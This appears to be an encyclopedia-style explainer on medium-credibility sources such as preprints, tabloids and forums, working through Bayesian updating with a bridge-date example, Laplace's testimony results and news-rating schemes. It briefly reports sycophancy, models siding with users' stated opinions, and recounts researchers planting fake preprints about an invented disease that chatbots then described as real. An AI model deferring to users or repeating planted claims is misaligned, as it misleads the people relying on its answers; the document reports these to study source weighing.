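# Medium-credibility sources and how language models weigh them

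## What a medium-credibility source is

A medium-credibility source is often right, but wrong often enough that readers should neither believe its claims by default nor dismiss them. Examples include tabloids, preprints, partisan news sites and forum posts by people who seem to know their subject. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, constantly encounter such sources because they learned from text of very uneven quality and many now search the web before answering. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people trust the output of these models too much, so users easily adopt a model's mistakes in weighing sources.

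Suppose a user asks a model when a certain bridge opened. From its training, the model assigns a 95% probability to 1934. A web search then finds an article on a regional news site that gives the date as 1931. About 70% of what this site reports is true. The model could answer 1934 and leave the article out, switch to 1931, or answer 1934 and add that a local site gives another date. The choice depends on how probable 1934 still is after the model accounts for the article, and on how much of the remaining doubt would be useful to the user.

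If the date 1931 came from a standard reference work compiled from the engineers' records, the model could adopt it and would seldom be wrong. If it came from a hoax site that makes up its stories, the model could ignore it, since the site would print 1931 whether or not it was the right year. The regional news site falls between these cases. A model that adopts everything the site reports accepts about three false claims for every seven true ones, and sometimes gives up a well-founded belief for a false one. A model that ignores the site misses the true claims, many of which (a council vote, a closed road) may appear nowhere else. For the bridge, the model should therefore treat 1934 as less probable than before, by an amount it can calculate with Bayes' theorem. If the model had known nothing about the bridge, the same article would have been its best evidence, and the natural answer would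 have been 1931, with the site named.

People face the same situation whenever somebody contradicts them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) describe three cases in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a survey of the mental mechanisms that protect people from misinformation. In the first, a drunk in the street announces that there is a white elephant around the corner, and the hearer rejects the claim. In the second, Gil, who looks about 22, says he is 29, and the hearer believes him, because Gil knows his own age and the hearer's guess was weak. In the third, Lucy, whom the hearer trusts, says Gil must be in his early thirties, but the hearer had felt fairly sure he was in his early twenties. The hearer must then revise either the belief about Gil or the good opinion of Lucy, and Sperber and colleagues say it is not immediately clear which. If the hearer treats both as probabilities, they can revise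 each a little. Likewise, after reading the article, the model can be somewhat less sure of 1934 and somewhat less impressed by the news site.

### Reliability, credibility, plausibility and confidence

Discussions of sources often confuse reliability with credibility. Reliability is how often a source's claims of a given kind turn out to be true, which for the news site is 70% of the time. Credibility is how trustworthy a reader, rating organisation or language model judges the source to be. A model might rate the news site highly because its name resembles that of a respected newspaper, or poorly because the name rarely appeared in its training text, but the site's reliability would be the same in either case. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) adopts from earlier research a distinction between presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a type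 of source, such as a government agency, and reputed credibility, which comes from what third parties report about the source. A source can have a lot of both kinds of credibility even if nobody has checked its claims.

Plausibility depends on the claim, not on who reports it. A steel road bridge could well have opened in 1931 but could not have opened in 1391. Confidence is the probability that the model already gives to its own answer, here 95% for 1934. A model trained on nothing about this bridge would have no such confidence but would still rate 1931 as plausible. Confidence can also exceed accuracy. Perhaps only 80% of the answers to which a model gives 95% are correct, and such a model will give good sources too little weight.

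According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. Both vary with the topic and the occasion, which is why the words "of a given kind" matter in the definition of reliability. They give the example of Joan, who can generally be trusted on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. The regional news site's 70% is also an average, perhaps of 90% on council meetings, which its reporters attend, and 50% on local history, which they copy from older articles. Only the second number applies to the claim about the bridge. Making these distinctions takes mental effort, and Sperber and colleagues observe that people often rely on a general impression of trustworthiness instead.

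Experimenters can vary these things separately. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked a model a numerical question, told it that a named news site had given a certain answer, and asked again. They produced the site's supposed answer by multiplying the true one by a third, a half, one, two or three, and they paired answers with sites so that a site's reliability was unrelated to the claim's accuracy. They could then measure source discernment, which means changing an answer more for a more reliable source, separately from truth discernment, which means changing it more when the claim would bring it closer to the truth. Schuster and colleagues removed the effects of confidence and plausibility by asking about fictional people, buildings and organisations, which no model could already know about, and offering two equally plausible values for each fact. If the model preferred one value after the researchers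 added source names, that preference had to come from the sources.

### How a language model meets a source

A source can reach a model through its training text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts a very large body of writing. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can then state without being given a document. For example, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave a language model called BART the words "The Sun", and it completed the Hemingway title *The Sun Also Rises* without any retrieved text.

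A model that learns facts this way has no dependable record of where they came from. It may have picked up 1934 from an engineering history and 1931 from the news site, but it can't look up which source gave which date. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes models that respond differently to similar questions mainly because of conflicting information in their training data. Such a model might say the bridge opened in 1934 but, when asked how old it was in 1940, answer nine years, which implies it opened in 1931.

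A source can also arrive as a document. In retrieval-augmented generation, a method that Lewis and colleagues introduced under that name, a system fetches documents at the time of the question and the model answers with their help. Their library was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which they had cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever converted the question and the passages into vectors (lists of numbers) and selected the passages whose vectors best matched that of the question. The model then worked out how likely each possible answer was in the light of each selected passage, and in one of the two versions of the system the final probability was a weighted sum over the passages:

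p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The first factor on the right is the weight of a passage, which grows with the match between passage and question. The formula has no factor for the reliability of the source. Training can push the retriever towards passages that lead to correct answers, but this reflects reliability only indirectly at best. That mattered little when the retriever searched a single encyclopedia. A search of the open web, however, can return the reference work, the regional news site and the hoax page side by side, all good matches for a question about the bridge.

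A user may also cite the source in a message, writing "I read that the bridge opened in 1931" and perhaps naming the news site. The model then has only the user's account of the article, and the user may have misread it or be thinking of a different bridge. Researchers have found that models tend to side with their users' opinions, which is known as sycophancy, so a model that accepts the claim may be deferring to the user rather than to the news site.

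When these routes give different answers, the result is a knowledge conflict. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. A context-memory conflict is between the model's parametric knowledge and a text in its context, an inter-context conflict is between two such texts, and the third kind is a contradiction within the model's own memory. The bridge is an example of the first, and would become an example of the second if the search had also returned an article that gave 1934. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) calls the first kind "internal" conflict and the second "external" conflict, but Xu's three categories are still in use, for example in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026).

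Xu and colleagues trace conflicts between model and document to two main causes. The model may be out of date because the world has changed since its training, or the document may contain misinformation, which they consider particularly relevant to facts that do not change. The cause affects how much weight a semi-reliable source should get. If the regional site lists a new mayor and the model's answer is the old one, both may have been right in their time, and the model should accept the site's answer even if the site is mediocre. But if they give different opening years for a bridge, at least one has always been wrong, and the article's being recent is no reason to prefer its date.

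### Kinds of semi-reliable source

Preprints are the best studied of these sources. A preprint is a scientific manuscript that researchers post on a public server before a journal has completed peer review, and it tends to contain errors of detail that a reviewer would have caught. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* compared clinical preprints with their later journal articles. The two versions agreed in interpretation in 96.2% of pairs and in the numerical results for the main outcome in 81.1%. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* found a similar pattern. Of 119 preprints with a published counterpart, 54.6% differed substantially from it in some way, 27.7% differed in the results for the main outcome, and only 1.7% differed in their conclusion. A preprint's conclusion is therefore considerably safer to repeat than its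 exact figures.

These percentages probably make preprints as a class look more reliable than they are. About a quarter of preprints never reach a journal, so they have no published version to be compared with. Matching the journal version also doesn't guarantee that a preprint is correct, because reviewers miss errors too.

Preprint servers can also carry fabricated studies. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen time and eye-rubbing. Tangermann recounts in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. Smithsonian magazine, citing *Nature*, reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described the condition as intriguing and relatively rare, Google's Gemini attributed it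 to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers came in response to questions that didn't mention bixonimania. Several newer generations of chatbots have been released since then, so the episode is weak evidence about current models. It does show that a reasonable opinion of a type of source can mislead in a particular case, since these two studies were fake even though most clinical preprints are honest work.

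No comparable figures are available here for the other common kinds of source, so these descriptions are rough. A tabloid usually starts from something that happened and then exaggerates it, so the basic event is more reliable than the descriptions and numbers. A partisan outlet goes wrong mostly in what it selects and how it frames it. Its errors lean in a predictable direction, so a report that embarrasses its own side deserves more trust than the outlet's average report. On a forum, posters vary enormously in competence, and a reader can seldom check it. A user-edited site such as Wikipedia may be good on average, but a particular page can be wrong on the day someone reads it or disagree with another page. One of the data sets that Xu and colleagues list for studying conflicting texts consists of 2,210 items that human annotators prepared from Wikipedia, which Lewis and colleagues used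 as their entire document collection.

### Research on people

Experiments on source credibility are much older than language models. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students articles on four current disputed questions, including whether a practicable atomic submarine was possible and whether antihistamines should remain on sale without prescription. Each article had the same text for all students, but the source named at the end varied. Some students read that the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Hovland and Weiss recorded the students' opinions before the reading, directly after it and four weeks later, and 61 students completed all three rounds.

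Immediately after the students read the articles, the share of cases in which opinion had moved towards the article, minus the share in which it had moved away, was 23.0% for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones. The students had learned the facts equally well from both, so the source's name affected their acceptance of the content but not their understanding of it. Four weeks later the gap had closed, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source.

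All eight sources were near the top or bottom of the credibility scale. Between 81% and 95% of the students called each high-credibility source trustworthy, compared with between 1% and 21% for the low-credibility sources, which included a mass-circulation picture magazine, a right-wing columnist and a movie-gossip columnist. The modern equivalents of these low-credibility sources are the tabloids and partisan sites that one would now place in the middle. The experiment shows that a source's name can change how much people shift their opinions, but not how much they shift for a source they half trust.

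Research on language models long had much the same gap. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that earlier work on knowledge conflicts either sorted sources into two classes, such as correct and incorrect, or left their quality implicit. Their experiment uses 132 real news sites with graded reliability scores. They also surveyed 299 American users of language models, most of whom agreed that a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source. That principle establishes which sources should count more, but not how far the regional news site should move a model that is 95% sure of 1934.

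## How far a semi-reliable report should move a belief

Bayes' theorem combines two quantities. One is the prior, the probability of a claim before anyone hears the report. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Together they give the posterior, the probability of the claim after the report. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A claim with a probability of 75% has odds of 3 to 1, or simply 3, because it is three times as likely to be true as false. In odds, the theorem is a single multiplication:

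posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = p(report | claim true) / p(report | claim false)

A source that answers yes/no questions might affirm 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so it multiplies the odds of a claim by 2.33 whatever the prior. A reader who gave the claim a probability of 50% should now give it 70%. A prior of 10% rises to 21%, and a prior of 0.1% rises to only 0.23%. The source's "yes" makes a claim more likely than not only if the prior is above 30%.

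In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann define a less than fully reliable source by two probabilities, the chance p that it affirms a true claim and the chance q that it affirms a false one. They require that p be greater than q and q greater than zero. If q were zero, a single report would make the claim certain. If p and q were equal, the report would not change the reader's belief. A medium-credibility source lies between these extremes, and the closer q is to p, the closer the posterior stays to the prior. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), which derives Bayesian updating from axioms about preferences, includes this last property among the axioms.

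People often confuse a report's likelihood ratio with its source's reliability. A weather site in a desert town could forecast a dry day every day and be right 95% of the time, but its forecasts would be worthless as evidence because it would publish the same one before a storm. A partisan news site's likelihood ratio varies from story to story. The site might print a story that flatters its own party 90% of the time if the story were true and 60% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 1.5. It might print a story that embarrasses the party 30% of the time if true and 2% of the time if false, a ratio of 15. A reader who knew only the site's overall accuracy would give both stories the same weight.

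### The bridge and its 51 possible years

A bridge could have opened in any of 51 years, from 1910 to 1960. The model gives 1934 a probability of 95% and divides the remaining 5% equally among the other 50 years, so each of them, including 1931, gets 0.1%. The regional news site prints the right year 70% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the 50 wrong years, it prints any particular wrong year with a probability of 0.3/50, or 0.6%.

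To find the posterior, the model multiplies the prior of each year by the probability that the site would have printed 1931 if that year were the right one:

| Opening year | Prior | Chance that the site prints 1931 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.1% | 70% | 0.00070 | about 10% |
| 1934 | 95% | 0.6% | 0.00570 | about 85% |
| The other 49 years together | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.00029 | about 4% |

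The posteriors are the products divided by their sum. The article has made 1931 about a hundred times as probable as it was, but the model should still answer 1934. A 15% chance of being wrong is large enough that a user who needs the exact date might want to know about it.

The likelihood ratio here is 0.7/0.006, or about 117, compared with 2.33 for the yes/no source, though both are right 70% of the time. The ratio is higher because a mistaken site could have given any of 50 wrong years and would rarely have given 1931. If the model had initially given all 51 years the same probability, the article would have raised the probability of 1931 to exactly 70%, the site's own reliability.

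Now suppose that half of the site's errors about this bridge are the date 1931, because construction began that year and writers on local history often mistake it for the opening. The site is still right 70% of the time, but if the bridge did not open in 1931, the site now prints 1931 with a probability of 15% instead of 0.6%. The likelihood ratio falls to 4.7, so the probability that the bridge opened in 1931 rises to only about 0.5%, and the probability of 1934 stays close to 95%. Two sites with the same accuracy can therefore deserve very different weight, and a rating that gives only the percentage of correct claims doesn't determine how far either site should move a belief.

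Laplace derived this result in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his 1820 treatise on probability, where a witness reports which numbered ticket was drawn from an urn. He assumed that a mistaken witness was equally likely to name any of the other tickets, and warned that this assumption fails when some tickets look more like the drawn one than others do. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, his account for general readers, gives an example with 1,000 tickets and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten and announces number 79. If he has no reason to prefer any ticket when he lies, the probability that 79 was drawn is 90%. If he has bet on 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability drops to 9/120, or 7.5%.

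He then replaced the tickets with 999 black balls and one white ball, and had the same witness announce that the white ball was drawn. The prior is again one in a thousand, but the probability after the announcement is only 9/1008, or about 0.9%. The result differs because a witness who lies about a black ball can name only white, whereas one who lies about a ticket has 999 wrong numbers to choose from. Testimony for an improbable claim is therefore weaker when the claim is also easy to make falsely. The common rule of thumb that an improbable claim always needs an exceptionally good source is too broad, because every ticket number is improbable beforehand, and people rightly believe an ordinary witness who reads one out.

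A source that is usually wrong can still provide evidence. Laplace pointed out that if one of two tickets is drawn, a witness who is right 40% of the time makes the number he announces less probable. With three tickets, any witness who is right more than a third of the time makes it more probable. If there are 51 possible years and a news site's errors are evenly spread, its report has a likelihood ratio of 5.6 even if the site is right only 10% of the time. A report of a different year would hardly change the belief of a model that was 95% sure of 1934, but it would be useful to a model that had no other information.

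### A second report of the same year

If a second news site also gives 1931, the effect depends on where it got the date. If the site is as reliable as the first, with evenly spread errors, and its reporter consulted separate records, the model can apply the likelihood ratio of 117 again. This raises the probability of 1931 from about 10% to about 93%. If the second site copied the first, it would have printed 1931 whether or not the date was correct, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at about 10%.

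Often the model can't tell which of these happened. It can then average over the two possibilities, and even a small chance of copying matters a great deal:

| Chance that the second site copied the first | 1931 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 7% |
| 10% | 45% | 53% |
| 50% | 16% | 79% |
| 100% | 10% | 85% |

Two independent sites would rarely choose the same wrong year out of 50 possible ones, so when both give the same wrong year, copying is by far the most likely explanation. A model that counts pages without checking their sources will give far too much weight to a date that many pages copied from one article.

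Laplace found the same contrast. Suppose two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, both report that number 2 was drawn from an urn of 100 numbers. If they have not secretly agreed on an answer, the probability that they are right is 2079/2080. With only two numbers in the urn it would be 21/22, because two liars would both have to name the same wrong number. He added that the probability is much lower if two witnesses who mean to deceive have been able to hear one another.

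The formal condition is conditional independence. Once the truth about the claim is fixed, one source's report must not change the probability of the other's. Bovens and Hartmann describe each source as tuned in to its own item of information and unaffected by the others. Separate newsrooms can easily fail this condition, for example if both relied on the same plaque. Even when it holds, a common mistake makes agreement weaker evidence. If half of each site's errors give the year construction began, two independent reports of 1931 take it to only about 2%.

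If the second site is independent and instead reports 1934, the two reports' effects on the odds between 1931 and 1934 cancel, and those odds return to 950 to 1. The other years become less likely because neither site named them, so the probability of 1934 ends slightly above 99.8%, higher than before the model read anything. Laplace showed that for yes/no claims that start at 50%, when all witnesses are equally truthful, only the difference between the number of witnesses for and against matters. Five witnesses for a claim and three against have the same effect as two for it and none against.

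Unlike independent confirmation, retelling makes a report weaker evidence. Laplace calculated that the probability of an announced number falls toward its prior as the report passes through a longer chain of witnesses, each repeating what the previous one told him. If an old newspaper is right about the opening year 70% of the time and the news site repeats old newspapers correctly 70% of the time, the site's date is right about 49% of the time. This is one way a site that is 70% reliable overall could be only 50% reliable on local history. At 50%, a single report would put the probability of 1931 at about 5%.

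### When nobody knows how reliable the source is

A reader has no percentage to put into the formula for an unfamiliar forum poster. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two well-known ways of handling this. In the simpler one, from a 2003 book by Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either a truth-teller, whose reports are always correct, or a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The reader starts with one probability that the claim is true and another that the source is a truth-teller, and updates both after a report.

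Take a claim with a prior of 10% and a source that is as likely to be a truth-teller as a randomiser. A randomiser affirms half the time. The source affirms the claim, which could have come about in three ways:

| Claim | Source | Probability of this case and a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| True | Truth-teller | 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.050 |
| True | Randomiser | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| False | Randomiser | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 |

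If a claim starts at 10% and its source is equally likely to be a truth-teller or a randomiser who says "yes" half the time, the probability of hearing "yes" is 0.3. Cases in which the claim is true make up 0.075 of that, so a "yes" raises the claim's probability to 25%. It also lowers the probability that the source is a truth-teller from 50% to 17%. A hearer can make the same two adjustments when Lucy, whom he trusts, says that Gil is older than he looks. Had the claim started at 90%, the same "yes" would have raised trust in the source to 64%. With this kind of randomiser, a "yes" raises trust in the source if the reader already thought the claim more likely than not, and lowers it if the reader thought it less likely than not.

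Few real sources are perfect, and even fewer answer by tossing a coin, but Merdes and colleagues defend the model as a minimal description of what a reader knows about a stranger. The coin represents ignorance about how an unreliable source arrives at its reports. For a single report, the reader can also replace the mixture with its average, a source that affirms 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* makes the same reduction for an agent who does not know which of two processes produced a signal.

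Treating reliability as all-or-nothing causes trouble when a source has a track record. If the news site either always tells the truth or picks years at random, with probabilities that give its reports a 70% chance of being right, then its article about the bridge lowers the probability that it is a truth-teller from 69% to about 10%. That figure may be fair for the article, but it is absurdly low for the site. A model that had checked 100 of the site's reports and found 70 correct could instead treat reliability as a rate. The bridge article would then lower its estimate of that rate from 70% to about 69.4%.

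Olsson's model, one of two that Merdes and colleagues examine, treats reliability as a rate. The reader spreads probability over every value from 0 to 1, where 1 is a source that is always right, 0.5 is a randomiser and 0 is a consistent liar. If the average falls below 0.5, the reader treats the source's report as evidence against what it says.

### Judging a source by its message

In both models, the reader judges the source partly by whether its message agrees with what the reader already believes. This follows from Bayes' theorem, though it can look like prejudice. A well-informed person would be very unlikely to say that the Earth is flat, so hearing someone say it is evidence that the speaker is not well informed. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a social media user, Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance endorse the claim that vaccination causes autism. It seems reasonable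 for her to trust the acquaintance less and, if she had thought him very reliable, to become a little less sure that the claim is false.

Often this is also the only method available. Merdes and colleagues contrast this method, expectation-based updating, with outcome-based updating, which compares a source's past reports with what later proved true. A manufacturer can find out how accurate a pregnancy test is because it soon becomes clear who was pregnant, but nobody has a comparable record for most forum posters.

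People appear to use both the source and the message. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 91 people to rate how convincing claims were from 0 to 10, then to rate them again as statements by a particular speaker. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. On average, ratings rose by 1.9 points for reliable speakers and fell by 0.72 for unreliable ones. The drop suggests that people treated some speakers as worse than uninformative, which Olsson's model allows but the truth-teller model does not. Another 131 people rated the speakers before and after seeing them make a claim, and these ratings changed differently depending on whether the claim was expected or unexpected.

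A reader who holds a mistaken belief can lose trust in a source for correctly contradicting it. Suppose a claim is true, but a reader gives it only a 10% chance. A source affirms it three times, and the reader initially puts the source's reliability at 67% on average, with every value from 0 to 1 still possible. If the reader applies Olsson's equations after each report, the claim's probability rises to 18%, then to 21%, and then falls to 19%. It falls because the first two reports lower the reader's trust in the source to 55% and then to 47%, and once trust is below 50%, the reader counts the third affirmation as evidence against the claim.

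Collins and colleagues warn that this process can also occur between groups. Once supporters of rival parties treat each other's evidence as support for the opposite conclusion, their views can diverge quickly, even though each side's updating looks rational from its own starting point.

Merdes and colleagues measured how much this kind of updating helps readers. Simulated agents received ten yes/no reports from one source, whose true accuracy the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. Agents that revised their trust after each report, by either model, ended up about as accurate as an agent that kept its trust fixed at 66%. None of them learned to detect a consistent liar, because they began with mild trust and took the liar's consistency as a sign of reliability.

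The researchers then told the agents how often the claim was true in general. When this base rate was extreme, knowing it made the agents that estimated the source's reliability with Olsson's model more accurate if the source was a liar. But if the source was reliable, they did worse than the fixed-trust agent, because their expectations were so strong that they nearly ignored the reports. A language model that is 95% sure of an answer has expectations about as strong, so it could easily dismiss reliable sources as well as unreliable ones.

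Some of the error comes from updating on one report at a time. In the earlier example, the source is equally likely to be a truth-teller or a randomiser, and the claim has a prior of 10%. Suppose the source affirms the claim twice, and a randomiser tosses a new coin each time. A reader who considers both reports together gives the claim a probability of 36% and the source a 29% chance of being a truth-teller. A reader who updates after each report, and treats the two new probabilities as independent, arrives at 32% and 9%. The second reader ignores that, after the first "yes", the truth of the claim and the source's honesty are positively correlated. This reader can also reach different conclusions when the same reports arrive in a different order, which is hard to defend as rational.

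Reconsidering the whole record every time avoids this error, but Merdes and colleagues don't regard it as a full solution. The final belief then depends on the trust the reader began with, and the revised trust has no separate effect. In the truth-teller model, a single inconsistency also reduces trust to zero, because a truth-teller never contradicts itself. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model explains how to estimate a source's reliability accurately from only its reports and one's own uncertain beliefs. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, had already identified conditions in which no strategy for estimating the quality of evidence helps.

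Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, make a more pessimistic argument about readers who follow a single source. They describe a learner who is initially 60% confident that a source is trustworthy. Each new instalment from the source is four times as probable if the source is trustworthy as it is under a rival hypothesis. Over three updates, the learner's trust rises to 86%, 96% and then 99%. Asher and Hunter say that this can happen even if the later instalments only repeat the earlier ones.

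That last claim depends on the learner mistakenly counting a repeated story as new evidence. A repeated story, like a copied article, has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a learner who recognised the repetition would stop at 86%. Real readers may well fail to recognise it, so the result plausibly describes how people become attached to a source. It gives weaker support to the claim that ideal Bayesian reasoning leads to that attachment.

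Asher and Hunter's other argument concerns sources that have an answer to every objection and attack the credibility of anyone who disagrees, a property they call argumentative completeness. If a learner trusts such a source and accepts new sources only when it has no argument against them, the learner will never accept outside evidence. Asher and Hunter prove that a well-meaning opponent then has no winning strategy. Their remedy is to discount a source's attacks on its rivals. A learner who starts with 60% trust in one source and 40% in another can keep learning from both if the first source's attacks aren't allowed to reduce trust in the second to zero. For a language model, this would mean giving little weight to a web page's warning against other websites.

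Other replies use evidence from outside the loop. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018), a published version of the simulation code, reports that judging sources by their messages fails systematically under unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess about reliability when background knowledge is accurate enough. A language model usually knows a lot about well-documented subjects, so it has reason to trust a site less for getting famous dates wrong. It has much less reason to do so when the site seems to have the wrong date for an obscure bridge.

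One can also estimate a source's accuracy by testing it on questions with known answers. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by Bovens and Hartmann, evaluates this kind of calibration as one strategy for getting useful results from imperfect instruments. If the regional news site gave the right opening year for 35 of 50 other bridges whose dates are undisputed, the 70% estimate of its accuracy would no longer depend on the model's belief about this bridge.

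When nobody knows the right answers, agreement between sources can still help estimate their reliability. Laplace suggested estimating the reliability of judges from how often they are unanimous. If three equally reliable judges agree in half of their cases, each must be right about 79% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is right about 98% of the time. But the method assumes that the judges decide independently. If they copied one another, they would always agree, and the formula would give each a reliability of 100% even if they were often wrong.

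### Assumptions behind the numbers

The results of these calculations are only as good as the prior they start from. If the model gives 95% to answers that are right only 80% of the time, it should start with 80% on 1934 and 0.4% on each other year. The news site's article then raises 1931 to about 32%, rather than 10%, and lowers 1934 to about 55%.

The prior must also leave out the report. A language model may have read the news site's article during training, so its 0.1% for 1931 may already partly reflect the article. If so, finding the article again in a web search would add little, and applying the full likelihood ratio would count it twice. Since the model can't look up which texts shaped its belief, it can't reliably correct for this.

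The likelihood ratio also has to account for how the report reached the reader. If the search system returns a random page about the bridge, the calculation needs no change. But if a user looked through 20 pages and quoted only the one that disagreed with the model, the 19 omitted pages are also evidence.

Philosophers have objected in particular to modelling unreliable sources as randomisers. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, argues that an unreliable source may be systematically biased instead, and *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* adds that even reliable instruments make random errors, which the truth-teller model leaves out. The choice of model affects the long-held view that varied evidence confirms a claim more strongly than the same amount of evidence from one source. In Bovens and Hartmann's model this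 view sometimes fails, because a source that keeps giving the same answer seems less and less likely to be a randomiser. But a biased source would also keep giving the same answer, so consistency doesn't show that a source is reliable. When Claveau replaced randomisers with biased sources, fully independent evidence again confirmed a claim more strongly than fully dependent evidence, though at intermediate degrees, more independence did not always mean stronger confirmation. Bias is the more realistic assumption for tabloids and partisan sites, whose errors tend to run in one direction.

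Finally, the calculation needs reliability figures that reflect the differences between sources. Software that stores what an AI agent has learned sometimes uses one fixed reliability figure for everything. In tests reported in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), this did slightly worse than accepting the latest statement.

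## Why the middle of the credibility scale is hard to define

Several organisations publish scores for news sources, but a score of 70 out of 100 doesn't mean that 70% of an outlet's claims are true, so it can't be put directly into Bayes' theorem as the source's reliability. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* that credibility has no single accepted definition and no standard scale. Some raters score working practices, some count known errors, and some record whether a group of people could agree. The choice of measure matters most for outlets in the middle, because a careful newspaper does well on all of these measures and a hoax site does badly.

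### How the main schemes grade a source

NewsGuard is a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
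| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

A NewsGuard analyst examines the site, drafts an assessment, and asks the publisher for comment if the site may fail a criterion. At least one senior editor and the company's co-CEOs then review the draft. A score of 100 means "High Credibility", 75 to 99 "Generally Credible", 60 to 74 "Credible with Exceptions", 40 to 59 "Proceed with Caution", and anything lower "Proceed with Maximum Caution". The company used to show readers a green mark for 60 or more and a red one for less. It now displays the number, though NewsGuard's *Note to Users* explains that the scoring did not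 change.

A NewsGuard score is less precise than it looks because a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard concedes that this can reduce precision, but considers partial points unworkable for people who rate thousands of sites. Eight different combinations of passes and failures add up to exactly 60, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell which one a site has. In seven of them, the site passes the top two criteria in the table, which are most closely related to accuracy. Such a site might, for example, report accurately but neglect corrections, mix news with opinion, hide its owner and leave advertising unlabelled. In the eighth, the site fails both accuracy criteria and passes everything else.

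The 22-point criterion doesn't measure the error rate either, because a site can pass it if its errors are generally minor or on insignificant topics. The regional news site that gives 1931 for the bridge could pass even though 30% of its claims are false, if most of its mistakes are about things like when a bridge opened. Forums usually get no score, because NewsGuard does not apply the nine criteria to platforms that mainly host users' posts with limited vetting.

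Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, gives each outlet a factual score from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, in the version of August 2026, uncorrected failures in fact checks over the past five years make up 40% of this score, poor sourcing 25%, lack of transparency 25% and one-sidedness 10%. Its worked example is an outlet with four failed fact checks and penalties of 6, 7 and 6 in the other categories:

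0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.10 × 6 = 5.45

Scores from 4.5 to 6.4 count as "Mixed", the middle of the factual scale. An outlet with no failed fact checks could still be rated "Mixed", since the other three categories can contribute up to 6 points in total.

The fact-check category counts failed fact-checks without dividing them by the number of stories, so four failures count equally against an outlet with 100,000 articles and one with 200. The count also depends on which articles fact-checkers choose. Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) point out in *NELA-GT-2018* that fact-checkers concentrate on articles that attract a lot of attention. The regional news site may have no failures simply because nobody has checked it.

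The site's high, medium and low credibility ratings come from a separate calculation. An outlet gets up to 4 points for its factual rating, up to 3 for lack of political bias, up to 2 for traffic and 1 for having existed for ten years. It loses 1 or 2 points if it comes from a country with little press freedom. A total of 6 or more means high credibility, 3 to 5 medium and 0 to 2 low. Two invented outlets illustrate how this can work out:

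| Outlet | Facts | Bias | Traffic | Age | Total | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and popular, slight lean, "Mixed" facts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | High |
| New and little read, partisan, "High" facts | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Medium |

An outlet can get a better credibility rating than one with a better factual record if it publishes in a country with more press freedom. Media Bias/Fact Check gives the example of the *Bangkok Post*, whose score drops from 6 points to 5 because of limited press freedom in its country. That deduction makes it a medium-credibility source.

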